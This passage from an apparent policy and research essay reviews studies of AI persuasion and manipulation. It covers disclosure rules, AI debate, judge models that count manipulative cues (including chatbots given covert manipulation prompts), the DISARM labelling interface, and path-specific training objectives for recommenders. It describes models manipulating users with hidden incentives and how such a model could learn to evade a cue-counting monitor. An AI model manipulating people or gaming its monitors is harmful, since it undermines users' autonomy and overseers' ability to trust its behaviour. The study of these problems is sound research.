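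That is a large reduction, but disclosure doesn't reliably remove the effect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their support (Nature Asia, 2025). Telling people only that their partner is an AI may do even less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce persuasion.

Disclosure can also make people discount good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to talk people out of economic misconceptions without fabricating evidence. Some participants first received a message suggesting that ChatGPT had a partisan bias, and it was less persuasive with them. The message made these participants more resistant to the consensus view of academic economists, which is not the purpose of a disclosure rule.

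The honest prosecutor example shows another limit, because the judge knows his goal and convicts 60 people anyway. Knowing how he designed the investigation would change the verdicts of a judge who requires 90% certainty but has been treating incriminating results as proof. Once she learned that half of the people incriminated are innocent, she would acquit all 60. She wouldn't learn this from a notice that says "this chatbot aims to persuade you". To help her, the notice would have to list the searches the system ran and the ones it chose not to run.

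A checker can easily confirm that a notice appeared before the conversation started. To confirm that the notice was true, they need the operator's instructions and the reward signal used in training, and even those might not reveal an unintended tendency to argue one side. A campaign chatbot has a goal to disclose, but a general-purpose assistant may argue opposite sides in different conversations, depending on who is paying for them.

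### Requiring the strongest counter-evidence

A rule could instead require a system to present the best evidence against whatever it recommends. The friend listing plane crashes would also have to say how rarely planes crash, and the car seller would have to mention the engine repairs. This would prevent many omissions without asking listeners to be suspicious of everything.

A disclosure rule wouldn't have stopped the prosecutor, who reports everything he finds. He never ordered the test that would have cleared the 30 innocent people, so he has no such evidence to report. The rule would therefore have to cover how a system searches for evidence as well as what it answers, perhaps by requiring it to look for whatever would be most likely to prove it wrong.

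To check compliance, someone has to judge what a text leaves out. If the operator keeps a log of everything the system retrieved, a checker can look for important findings that never reached the user. Without a log, the checker has to search for counter-evidence independently, and someone must decide which piece is strongest. A system under pressure to persuade would benefit from picking an objection that sounds serious but is easy to answer.

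Language models may be unreliable at catching claims that are true but misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) let language-model judges answer "conflicting" for a group of cases that includes literally true claims that omit context that would change the impression. The judges used such verdicts too rarely, even though their instructions explicitly allowed them. A judge that labels a cherry-picked claim "supported" or "refuted" instead either lets a misleading answer through or calls a true statement false.

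Volume is also a problem for this rule. One fair objection might have little influence among 36 claims for the other side. Equal space for both sides is easy to measure, but requiring it would force an assistant to give half its answer to the case for a flat earth.

### An equally able opponent

In court, the defence presents its own case rather than relying on the prosecutor to do it. AI debate similarly has two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge choose between them, so each system has a reason to expose what the other left out.

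Suppose the prosecutor example also includes a defence lawyer who can order another test after seeing the prosecutor's result. Each of the 60 incriminated defendants is 50% likely to be guilty, so any further doubt leads to an acquittal. The defence can therefore design a test that raises a little doubt about almost everyone, and nearly all of them go free. If the prosecutor foresees this, his best plan is to settle every case beyond doubt, because no further test can change the judge's mind. The judge then convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. This result depends on the defence being able to design tests as well as the prosecutor can. If the defence can't order tests, the judge again convicts 60 defendants.

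Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is right only half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about it were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% overall, and from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views. A single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

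Debate was clearly better, although judges still got about 30% of the claims wrong. Part of the benefit may come simply from hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which giving the judge two consultants was the strongest alternative to debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports that the benefit of debate did not extend to weaker AI models acting as judges. People can't judge every message an AI system sends, so a developer would probably want a model to judge most of them. Good results with human judges don't show that this would work.

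Debate is also hard to reconcile with a rule that permits only honest argument. One side usually has to defend a false answer, and the instructions in that 2026 study forbid advisers to concede or abandon their assigned position, even if it conflicts with what they know. This is acceptable if everyone understands that the advocates are playing a role. But the safeguard is then the debate procedure, so a checker who read only one advocate's messages might conclude that it was misleading people.

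A checker can verify that both advocates used the same model, had access to the same sources and wrote roughly the same amount. Equal effort is harder to verify. Many personal decisions also have no obvious opposing side. Someone who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby has hundreds of options, and few people would sit through a debate about each.

### When the listener cannot keep up

A listener's ability to examine and reject the reasons she is given depends on her as well as on the message. An AI that makes 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes makes more than two a minute, which is faster than almost anyone could look them up.

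A more general objection to relying on honest argument is that a system much more able than the listener could choose among true and valid arguments to lead her almost anywhere, because she can't see what is missing or find the reply. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier work that fits this worry, in which judges agreed more often with a single AI adviser, and became less accurate, when the adviser was a stronger language model. An equally strong opponent would help reveal what was left out, but the listener would still have to choose between two arguments that she may not understand.

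People accept explanations they can't check, for instance from doctors. But patients can ask for a second opinion, and other doctors can discover and punish bad advice. These protections work because some other people understand the subject as well as the doctor does. If no human could follow an AI system's argument, the second opinion would have to come from another AI system, and people would need a reason to trust that one.

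The experiments with debaters suggest that the present gap is less extreme. The AI's lead depended on writing more and faster, so a limit on length and speed might remove much of it. A checker could enforce that limit by counting words. The drawback is that listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. The limit would also do little against a system that chose better arguments instead of making more of them.

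## Measuring manipulation in conversations

Manipulation has no agreed unit of measurement, so researchers usually use one of two kinds of measure. Process measures record the means a system used, such as how many of its messages contained a guilt trip. Outcome measures compare what people believed or did after the conversation with the beliefs or actions of people who had a different conversation or none.

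A means restriction is a rule about process, so a process measure tests it more directly than an outcome measure does. A process measure is also easier to use, because a developer can collect messages from a new model before releasing it, while an outcome measure needs hundreds of people and a topic on which it is ethical to mislead them. Outcomes still matter, partly because the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques depends on harm. If certain kinds of message reliably changed people's minds, a developer could count those messages instead of running an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues collected both measures from the same conversations, so their data can be used to check whether any kinds of message do this.

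### Conversations against cards

The nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each participant began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

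The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group read static cards, and the other two talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. What I'll call the manipulation prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The goal-only prompt gave it a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The cards also argued for one side, so the experiment measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading.

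After a second rating, participants received two requests. One asked for a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. The other involved money. Participants could give part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or trade it for a trial of the supplement. (The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

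A belief counted as flipped if the person started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. It counted as strengthened if the person started on the model's side, or at exactly 50, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. These measures are crude, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

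The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks outcomes that differed significantly between the two prompts.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only prompt | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: gave money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
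| Finance: belief strengthened* | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened* | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: belief flipped* | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Conversation had its largest effects in finance. The finance result on bonuses needs some care because participants staked the money on their own final plan, so the 62% could apparently include people who rejected the model's advice but felt well informed.

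The model did much worse in health, where it was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs under the goal-only prompt. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety guardrails on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other domains. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

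All twelve outcomes varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were often similar. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay even though their beliefs strengthened less, so the ranking of countries depends on whether a study measures beliefs or behaviour.

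### Eight cues

For the process measure, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues. These come from a taxonomy that El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024, in *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI*. It treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped choose the cues that they considered most threatening to people's ability to deliberate:

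- appeals to guilt, including guilt about doing nothing
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which sets some group apart and disparages it
- casting doubt on the person's environment, such as the people around them or the news media
- casting doubt on the person's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Some of the definitions cover honest messages too. "False urgency" means pressing someone to act by emphasising a limited timeframe, even if the deadline is real. A checker therefore doesn't have to verify the deadline, but the definition could also catch a truthful reminder that a stop-smoking programme closes tonight. Similarly, an assistant that correctly tells a user that a newspaper story is wrong has cast doubt on her environment, even though it is correcting an error.

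The list also has no entry for flattery, for leaving out inconvenient evidence, or for making more claims than anyone could check, so the honest prosecutor could score zero on all eight cues.

A judge model (a language model that labels another model's output) read every response in the policy studies. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under the manipulation prompt and 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. If cues occurred independently across responses, a person who received five responses under the goal-only prompt would have a 37% chance of meeting at least one. Cues probably cluster, which would make the true figure lower.

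The researchers also ran conversations in which a language model played the participant. The cue rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% under the manipulation prompt and 22.3% under the goal-only prompt. In control conversations, where the model was only asked to help the user reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The researchers also had more freedom to make the model adversarial when no real person would read its messages. A developer who tested only on simulated users might therefore rank the prompts correctly but badly overestimate how often real users meet these cues.

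### More cues, similar outcomes

In the policy studies, the manipulation prompt more than tripled the share of responses containing cues compared with the goal-only prompt, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two. Participants rated the model about equally helpful under both prompts, with averages of 4.25 out of 5 for the goal-only prompt and 4.24 for the manipulation prompt. They rated it slightly less balanced under the manipulation prompt (3.50 against 3.70).

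This doesn't prove that the extra cues had no effect. Among people who began on the other side, the share who switched was about 3 or 4 percentage points higher with the manipulation prompt. A rough 95% confidence interval, based on the study's counts, runs from about 3 points lower to almost 10 points higher. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of several points, which could matter a great deal in an election.

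Still, most of the model's effect must have come from something other than these cues. More than nine in ten responses under the goal-only prompt contained no cue, yet the model flipped far more people than the cards did. The experiments on political persuasion suggest that much of this effect came from the number of factual claims.

Three outcomes did differ between the two prompts, one in finance and two in health, and the cues may explain those differences. But the researchers had checked the judge model only on policy conversations, so they didn't use it to count cues in finance or health. Cue counts therefore can't be compared with outcomes in the domains where the prompt mattered most.

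### Fear, guilt, blame and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model maligned some group or cast doubt on the person's environment. None of the cues they tested was significantly associated with signing or paying.

These results don't establish that fear backfires or that blame works, because the cues were not assigned at random. The model chose when to use each one and could respond to what the participant had just said. For example, it may have used guilt when someone kept disagreeing, in which case the person's stubbornness would explain both the use of guilt and why they didn't change their mind.

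The topic could also explain the pattern. A persuader discussing the British proposal to withdraw tax breaks from private schools has an obvious group to malign, while one discussing facial recognition can tell frightening stories about innocent people in jail. If opinions about schools are easier to shift than opinions about policing, maligning will appear effective even if it does nothing.

Some of these correlations may also be due to chance. The researchers corrected their comparisons between groups for the number of tests they ran, but they report no such correction for the correlations. Eight cues and four outcomes would make 32 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance. The real number of tests was probably smaller, because the analysis left out the rarest cues. I would treat the signs of these correlations as a reason to run another experiment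 that instructs the model to use a randomly chosen cue in each conversation.

### How well a model can recognise a cue

Every cue count depends on the judge model. To test it, the researchers assembled 499 responses from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from earlier studies with people. They collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers and more from experts and their own team.

The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by two to five outside experts. Of the cues it flagged, 92.8% were present, and it found 93.8% of all the cues that were present. The researchers then built a harder set, with up to 100 responses for each cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. This set had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response, and the judge's accuracy against their labels fell to 57.3%. By their labels, about three in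 ten of its flags were wrong.

These figures pool all eight cues, so they don't show whether the judge recognises false urgency more reliably than an appeal to fear. Anyone writing a separate rule for each would want to know this. The figures also don't show the judge's accuracy in ordinary conversations, which presumably contain both clear and borderline cases.

The human raters disagreed too. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On a small sample from the harder set, alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge has captured a more stable version of the cues than laypeople have. The judge does agree with the experts more than laypeople do, but 0.15 is very low. The way the sample was chosen may partly explain the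 low values. When almost every response looks like a cue, the labels vary little, and alpha can be low even if two people often give the same label.

Disagreement among people limits how well an automated judge can score. Suppose two experts agree on 70% of hard cases. On the other 30%, a judge that must answer yes or no will match one expert and contradict the other, so its average score against the two can be at most 70% + 15% = 85%. It could score higher against one expert alone, but only by learning that expert's personal habits. More labels would help if the disagreements came from carelessness, but not if the experts have different ideas of when an appeal to guilt is fair.

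Language models used as judges in place of people can also disagree about manipulation. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three models rated 200 records of how language-model agents behaved in a simulated New York City. The judges agreed fairly well on how directly an agent pursued its goal (alpha 0.648), but much less on how susceptible it was to manipulation (0.204). *CONSCIENTIA* attributes the lower agreement to the difficulty of telling a harmless detour from a subtle attempt at manipulation using only the record of events.

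A judge could produce the graded score that Cohen's view of manipulation calls for by predicting what share of people would call a message manipulative. An invented deadline might score 95% and a frightening photograph 40%. Someone would still have to decide what score is too high, but the score would indicate how much people disagree about the message.

Small error rates matter when cues are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged a clean response 1% of the time for each of the eight cues, and these errors were independent, nearly 8% of clean responses would receive at least one false flag. That is close to the entire rate measured under the goal-only prompt. The control conversations suggest that errors are rarer than this in neutral text, since the judge flagged only 1.9% of those responses. But text that argues for a position contains more passages that resemble a cue without being one, and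 the researchers don't report a false-flag rate for such text.

### Predicting the change in belief

A checker might instead estimate the outcome directly from the transcript. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this on 1,035 people in the US and the UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Participants picked a question such as "Should I start investing?", rated a related statement from 0 to 100, and rated it again after five to ten exchanges with the model. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even if the investments are high-risk.

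Some participants talked to an ordinary assistant. Others talked to a model that had a hidden incentive and a prompt to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot or selling them something, or benign, favouring the user's wellbeing. Each of the three assistants was tested with and without a user profile that included the person's values and personality, giving six conditions. Unlike most tests of manipulation, this design separates tactics from aims, because a model can use the same guilt trip to sell a subscription or to get someone to rest.

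The researchers took prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion and found no correlation between the results and how far each participant's belief had moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between predicted and actual shifts, which account for about 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much movement and others too little.

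Along with the Google DeepMind results, this makes it harder to dismiss the gap between cues and outcomes as a quirk of one model or one set of topics. But Shen and colleagues compared the detection systems with the size of each shift, regardless of its direction, which weakens the comparison. A guilt trip that moved half of its targets towards the model's goal and the other half away from it would look as powerful as one that persuaded everybody.

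Better predictions of belief change would still not identify manipulation. People also change their beliefs when they hear good evidence, and an accurate predictor would predict those changes too. A restriction that penalised large predicted shifts would therefore penalise a doctor for correcting a dangerous misunderstanding. A predictor of belief change can also be used to make chatbots more persuasive, as the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was.

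### Showing users the tactics

Labels that are too unreliable to settle whether a message is manipulative may still help the person reading it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from some of the same researchers, tests an interface called DISARM that labels tactics during a conversation. It draws on Shen and colleagues' list of 17 tactics, which includes flattery and appeals to authority. DISARM groups these into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. A user can open a label to see the suspect words, how they might influence her, and the hidden incentive they could serve.

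The researchers first tried a prototype on 12 people. Participants liked the labels attached to messages. One had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how," and the label gave them a name for that feeling. Hardly anyone used a side panel that recorded every tactic, because it contained too much information. The researchers replaced it with a short summary. The early chatbot was so blatant that people noticed the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study.

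In that study, 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden objective for advice, with or without the DISARM interface. Those who used the interface moved 78% less towards the model's objective. They also considered the model's advice more biased and the model less ethical and reliable. People who learn that a chatbot is manipulating them don't necessarily know how to reply, so the researchers sorted 1,927 of the participants' messages into 16 ways of responding or pushing back.

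The size of this effect is puzzling if detected tactics have so little to do with how much people are swayed. DISARM probably worked mainly as a warning. It told people that the model had a hidden incentive and what it was, which is a good reason to distrust the model's advice whether or not any particular sentence contained a tactic. The experiment compared the whole interface with no interface, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the warning. A third group that saw the same warning with labels on randomly chosen sentences would help separate the two.

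Every participant in the main study faced a model that was trying to mislead them, so general suspicion was the right response. On an ordinary chatbot, the interface would mostly monitor honest advice. The paper acknowledges that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI in general. If DISARM labelled an accurate warning about a drug as an appeal to fear, a patient might ignore it and take the drug. Testing the interface on honest assistants would show how much good advice people reject because of false alarms.

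### Using a cue count

The safest use of a cue count is to compare two versions of a model on the same topics with the same prompts and the same judge. If the judge flags 80% of the responses that contain a cue and 4% of those that don't, an observed rate of 30.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 35%, and an observed 8.8% to about 6%. Correcting for the judge's errors changes both rates but not which one is higher. The comparison could still go wrong if one version manipulates more subtly than the other, because the judge would miss more of its cues and it would appear less manipulative than it is.

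A count also gives every cue the same weight, so a false promise about a cancer treatment counts as much as a mild suggestion that other people have already signed the petition. Adding cues makes sense only after someone has decided how bad each one is, and the correlations with belief change are too weak a basis for that decision. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting each cue separately, preferably with the judge's accuracy for that cue.

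The missing link between cues and outcomes matters less for a means restriction. If a rule forbids invented deadlines, a model breaks it by inventing one, even if the smoker ignores it. Enforcing the rule requires reliable evidence that the deadline was invented, and a judge model can help by flagging messages for people to check. Even if three in ten flags were wrong, as in the harder set, checking them would be far quicker than reading every message.

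A low count is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. A model could avoid all eight cues but mention only the studies that favour its conclusion, and it would score as well as a model that presented both sides. A count of zero in policy conversations also doesn't show how the model behaves when someone asks about sleeping tablets. If a developer rewarded the model for low counts, they would be even weaker evidence, because the model could learn to get low counts from the judge while still influencing people as before.

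## Removing the incentive to influence through forbidden causal paths

A developer who rewards a model for low cue counts still rewards any influence that the judge model fails to detect. Another approach changes how the reward is calculated in training, so that influencing people in a forbidden way doesn't increase it. The system then has no incentive to find a subtler guilt trip, because its score stays the same even if the guilt trip works.

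To remove this incentive, a designer needs a causal diagram of how actions lead to reward. A video may bring more clicks because the user enjoys it, and also because it makes her crave similar videos. If the diagram shows these as separate paths, the designer can remove the reward that comes through craving and keep the rest.

### Drawing the routes from action to reward

A causal influence diagram is a map of causes and effects, made of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses nodes for the system's decisions, the rewards it collects, and everything else that matters. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

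One of their examples is a recommender that earns reward for clicks:

- posts → clicks
- posts → opinions → clicks

Posts affect the user's clicks directly, because some interest her more than others. They can also change her opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks on. The designers want the recommender to adapt to her interests, but not to use polarising posts to make her clicks more predictable.

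Everitt and colleagues separate the routes using what they call a nested counterfactual. An example is the number of clicks a political post would get if the user held the opinions she would have formed after seeing an apolitical one. Calculating this number requires not only the arrows between nodes but also a function for each node except the decision, which gives the node's value from the nodes that point to it and from chance.

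A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable X if it collects reward partly by steering X. The formal test is to keep the system's decision the same but replace X with the value it would have had after some other decision. If this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has the incentive.

Such an incentive is possible if and only if there is a path of arrows from the decision to X and from X to the reward. Even with that path, the actual functions and probabilities may not create the incentive. For example, the recommender would have no incentive to steer opinions if users clicked equally often whatever they believed. The rule applies to a single decision, so for a series of decisions the designer has to assume a policy for the later ones.

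In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly than control incentives, to include side effects. A system may have no incentive to control a user's opinions even though every optimal policy changes them.

### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

Designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can ignore that effect when calculating the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to do this. It divides the world into robust state, which designers can write a sensible reward for, and delicate state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

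A person's political beliefs are a likely example of delicate state. It may be impossible to rank them, and it may be inappropriate for a company to do so even if it could. Other states are delicate for legal reasons. If a trading system earned reward for moving a share price, its trades could count as market manipulation, even if its designer had clearly specified the best price.

A path-specific objective credits an action only for effects that travel along permitted causal paths. At each decision, training calculates the score as follows:

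1. Choose a default action, such as showing a random article, and assume a policy for later decisions.
2. Predict how the delicate state would evolve after the default action.
3. For each action the system could take, predict how the robust state would evolve and what reward would follow, using the delicate state from step 2 throughout.
4. Add up the rewards, and favour the action with the highest total.

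If Z<sub>a</sub> is the delicate state that follows action *a*, and *d* is the default action, then:

Ordinary return = U(a, Z<sub>a</sub>)

Path-specific return = U(a, Z<sub>d</sub>)

In the diagram, this removes every arrow into the delicate state from the system's actions and from the robust state. No path then leads from the system's actions to the delicate state, so the system has no incentive to control it. A video that makes the user crave more videos gets the same score it would have got without the craving.

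The system can still respond to the real delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in for the 10 points. If the objective treats the person's position (the delicate state) as fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When a random move pushed the person aside, the agent took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

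They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, though it is less reassuring when the delicate state is a preference. A recommender trained this way would have no incentive to get Finley obsessed with jazz, but if it did so by accident, it would have an incentive to serve the obsession. The general version of the method starts each new decision from the user's current state, so it takes any existing preference as given, however it formed.

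The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been:

| Estimate | What the designer needs | Example for a user's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a trusted policy | A good simulation of the user and the system | Her tastes after random recommendations |
| Apply a rule for how the state changes | Knowledge of its usual course | Her favourite topic slowly becomes more of a favourite |
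| Freeze the state | A record of it, and little expected change | Her tastes stay as they are |

They think simulating a trusted policy is the most principled of these. But someone has to decide which policy to trust. If a company used its existing addictive feed as the default, training would score every new recommendation as if the user were already hooked.

### A test with simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks recommended articles and earned 1 point per click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the types of article they saw. Besides ordinary learning, the training process periodically replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. A network could therefore do well by making its users' tastes easier to predict.

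The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. They then changed the score that determined which networks to copy, using each of the three kinds of default in turn. Their trusted policy was a recommender that picked articles at random.

Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, and the random-recommender default did marginally better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

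Preferences still drifted, however. They drifted somewhat even when every recommendation was random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, which strengthens the preference even if the recommender has no incentive to do so.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter pressure from many sides. Assuming the same of a lonely user's attachment to a companion chatbot would be riskier. A state can also be unstable because the things that interest people also change them. If the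 articles that most interest a user also radicalise her, a recommender that selects articles only for their interest to her will radicalise her even with no incentive to do so.

The experiment also tested an earlier remedy, which moves each network to a different group of users at every training step so that it does not benefit from its own influence. This seemed to work at first, but mainly because it slowed learning, so the remedy could have looked successful in a shorter experiment. Later it made the networks more accurate, and their users' preferences ended up drifting more.

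### Blocking compulsion but not evidence

The simulated recommender's objective treated all changes of preference alike, but a means restriction has to distinguish between them. In an invented example with illustrative numbers, an app can send a user a neutral message, inform her about something, or hook her with a trick that makes her want to keep checking. The app's return is the immediate reward plus the value she later places on using it. That later value is 2 by default, 6 if the app informs her, and 9 if it hooks her.

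| How training calculates the return | Neutral | Informing | Hooking | Best action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary return | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 9 = 10 | Hooking |
| All influence blocked | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Neutral |
| Only the compulsive path blocked | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Informing |

Blocking all influence removes the reward for hooking the user, but also the reward for teaching them. Informing the user lowers the app's immediate reward by 1 point and no longer leads to any later reward.

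To block only compulsion, the designer has to model two causal paths to the user's later valuation, one through her understanding and one through a compulsive habit. The habit is then the delicate state, and the objective sets it to what it would have been after the neutral message, while still counting effects through understanding. The model of Bob and Diana did not separate these paths, so the designer could not block compulsion alone.

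The mathematics works for any choice of forbidden paths, so it doesn't help decide which ones to forbid. That decision requires a test for manipulation or for legitimate preference change, and people disagree about what the test should be.

The method also depends on attributing each change to the right path. Hooking raises the user's valuation by 7. If training wrongly credits a share *f* of that increase to evidence, hooking scores 3 + 7*f*. Informing scores 7, so hooking scores higher when *f* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

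That margin shrinks as the hook gets stronger. If hooking raised her valuation to 30, attributing just over 1/7 of the increase to evidence would make hooking the best action again. The margin is also 1/7 in the original example if the app has nothing useful to teach, because hooking then only has to beat the neutral message. Training can also err in the other direction. If it attributes more than three quarters of the effect of informing to compulsion, the neutral message becomes the best action and the app stops teaching.

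These errors are unlikely to stay random. Training favours whichever actions score highest, including hooks that the designer's model misclassifies as lessons. A quiz that sends constant reminders but contains a few facts might score well this way.

Some influence also travels along both routes in sequence. A language app might get someone to practise compulsively until she understands Spanish well enough to love it. Her understanding came through compulsion, so blocking compulsion also removes the credit for that understanding. Someone who wants to learn Spanish and is happy to be nagged into it may think this is a mistake.

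### Why experiments cannot supply the missing numbers

Scoring a hook with its compulsive path blocked requires knowing how the user would respond if she had received the hook but was no more hooked than after a neutral message. Nobody is ever in that situation. A randomised experiment can compare people who did and did not receive the hook, but this measures the hook's total effect, including the effect through the compulsive path.

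Farquhar and colleagues report that no experiment can identify the effects used in their objective, except those within a single time step. Suppose the robust state includes what a user has already watched. Today's recommendation changes her viewing history, which affects tomorrow's reward both directly and by changing her tastes. The objective combines the direct effect of her actual history with the tastes she would have developed under the default history. No experiment can observe both, because she has only one history.

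In a simulation, the designer knows how every variable depends on the others and can simulate the same user twice with the same chance events. For real people, the designer has to make further assumptions or settle for an approximation.

Even if the default estimate of the delicate state is wrong, the system has no incentive to control that state as long as the estimate does not depend on the system's action. It may recommend the wrong articles because it misjudges a reader's tastes, but it gains nothing by changing those tastes. Mistaking compulsion for understanding is a worse error, because the system is then rewarded for compulsion again, through the permitted path.

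The designer also has to decide which variables belong in the diagram and observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult when that state includes beliefs or cravings. An outside checker would need the diagram, the default and the simulation, because a transcript doesn't show which effects counted toward the reward during training.

### Penalising every shift in preference

It would be simpler to limit all influence, whatever the means. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried this with recommender systems by penalising preference shifts away from a trusted range. They score the items a user chooses by her preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with random recommendations, then add the three scores with equal weight. A recommender therefore gains less from a choice that appeals to the user only because her tastes have changed.

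The experiment used simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them towards those tastes. The table shows average total scores, with small rounding differences in the sums.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences with random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
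| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it concentrated users' preferences in one region. Judged by their original preferences, the items they chose had slightly negative value. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both their original preferences and those they would have developed with random recommendations. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as a slight cost. The penalised systems' higher total score is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because they were trained to maximise that total.

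In practice, a company could not train a manipulative system on real users as a test, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from 7,500 records of past interactions. The penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, judged by the simulated users' true preferences. The learned model ranked the two correctly and estimated 15.15 for the penalised system, close to the true score. But for the unpenalised system, which a safety check would most need to catch, it estimated 7.17, more than double the true score.

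All of these results come from simulated users, in a setting the researchers chose so that a long-horizon system would manipulate. Their method also assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong, but real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

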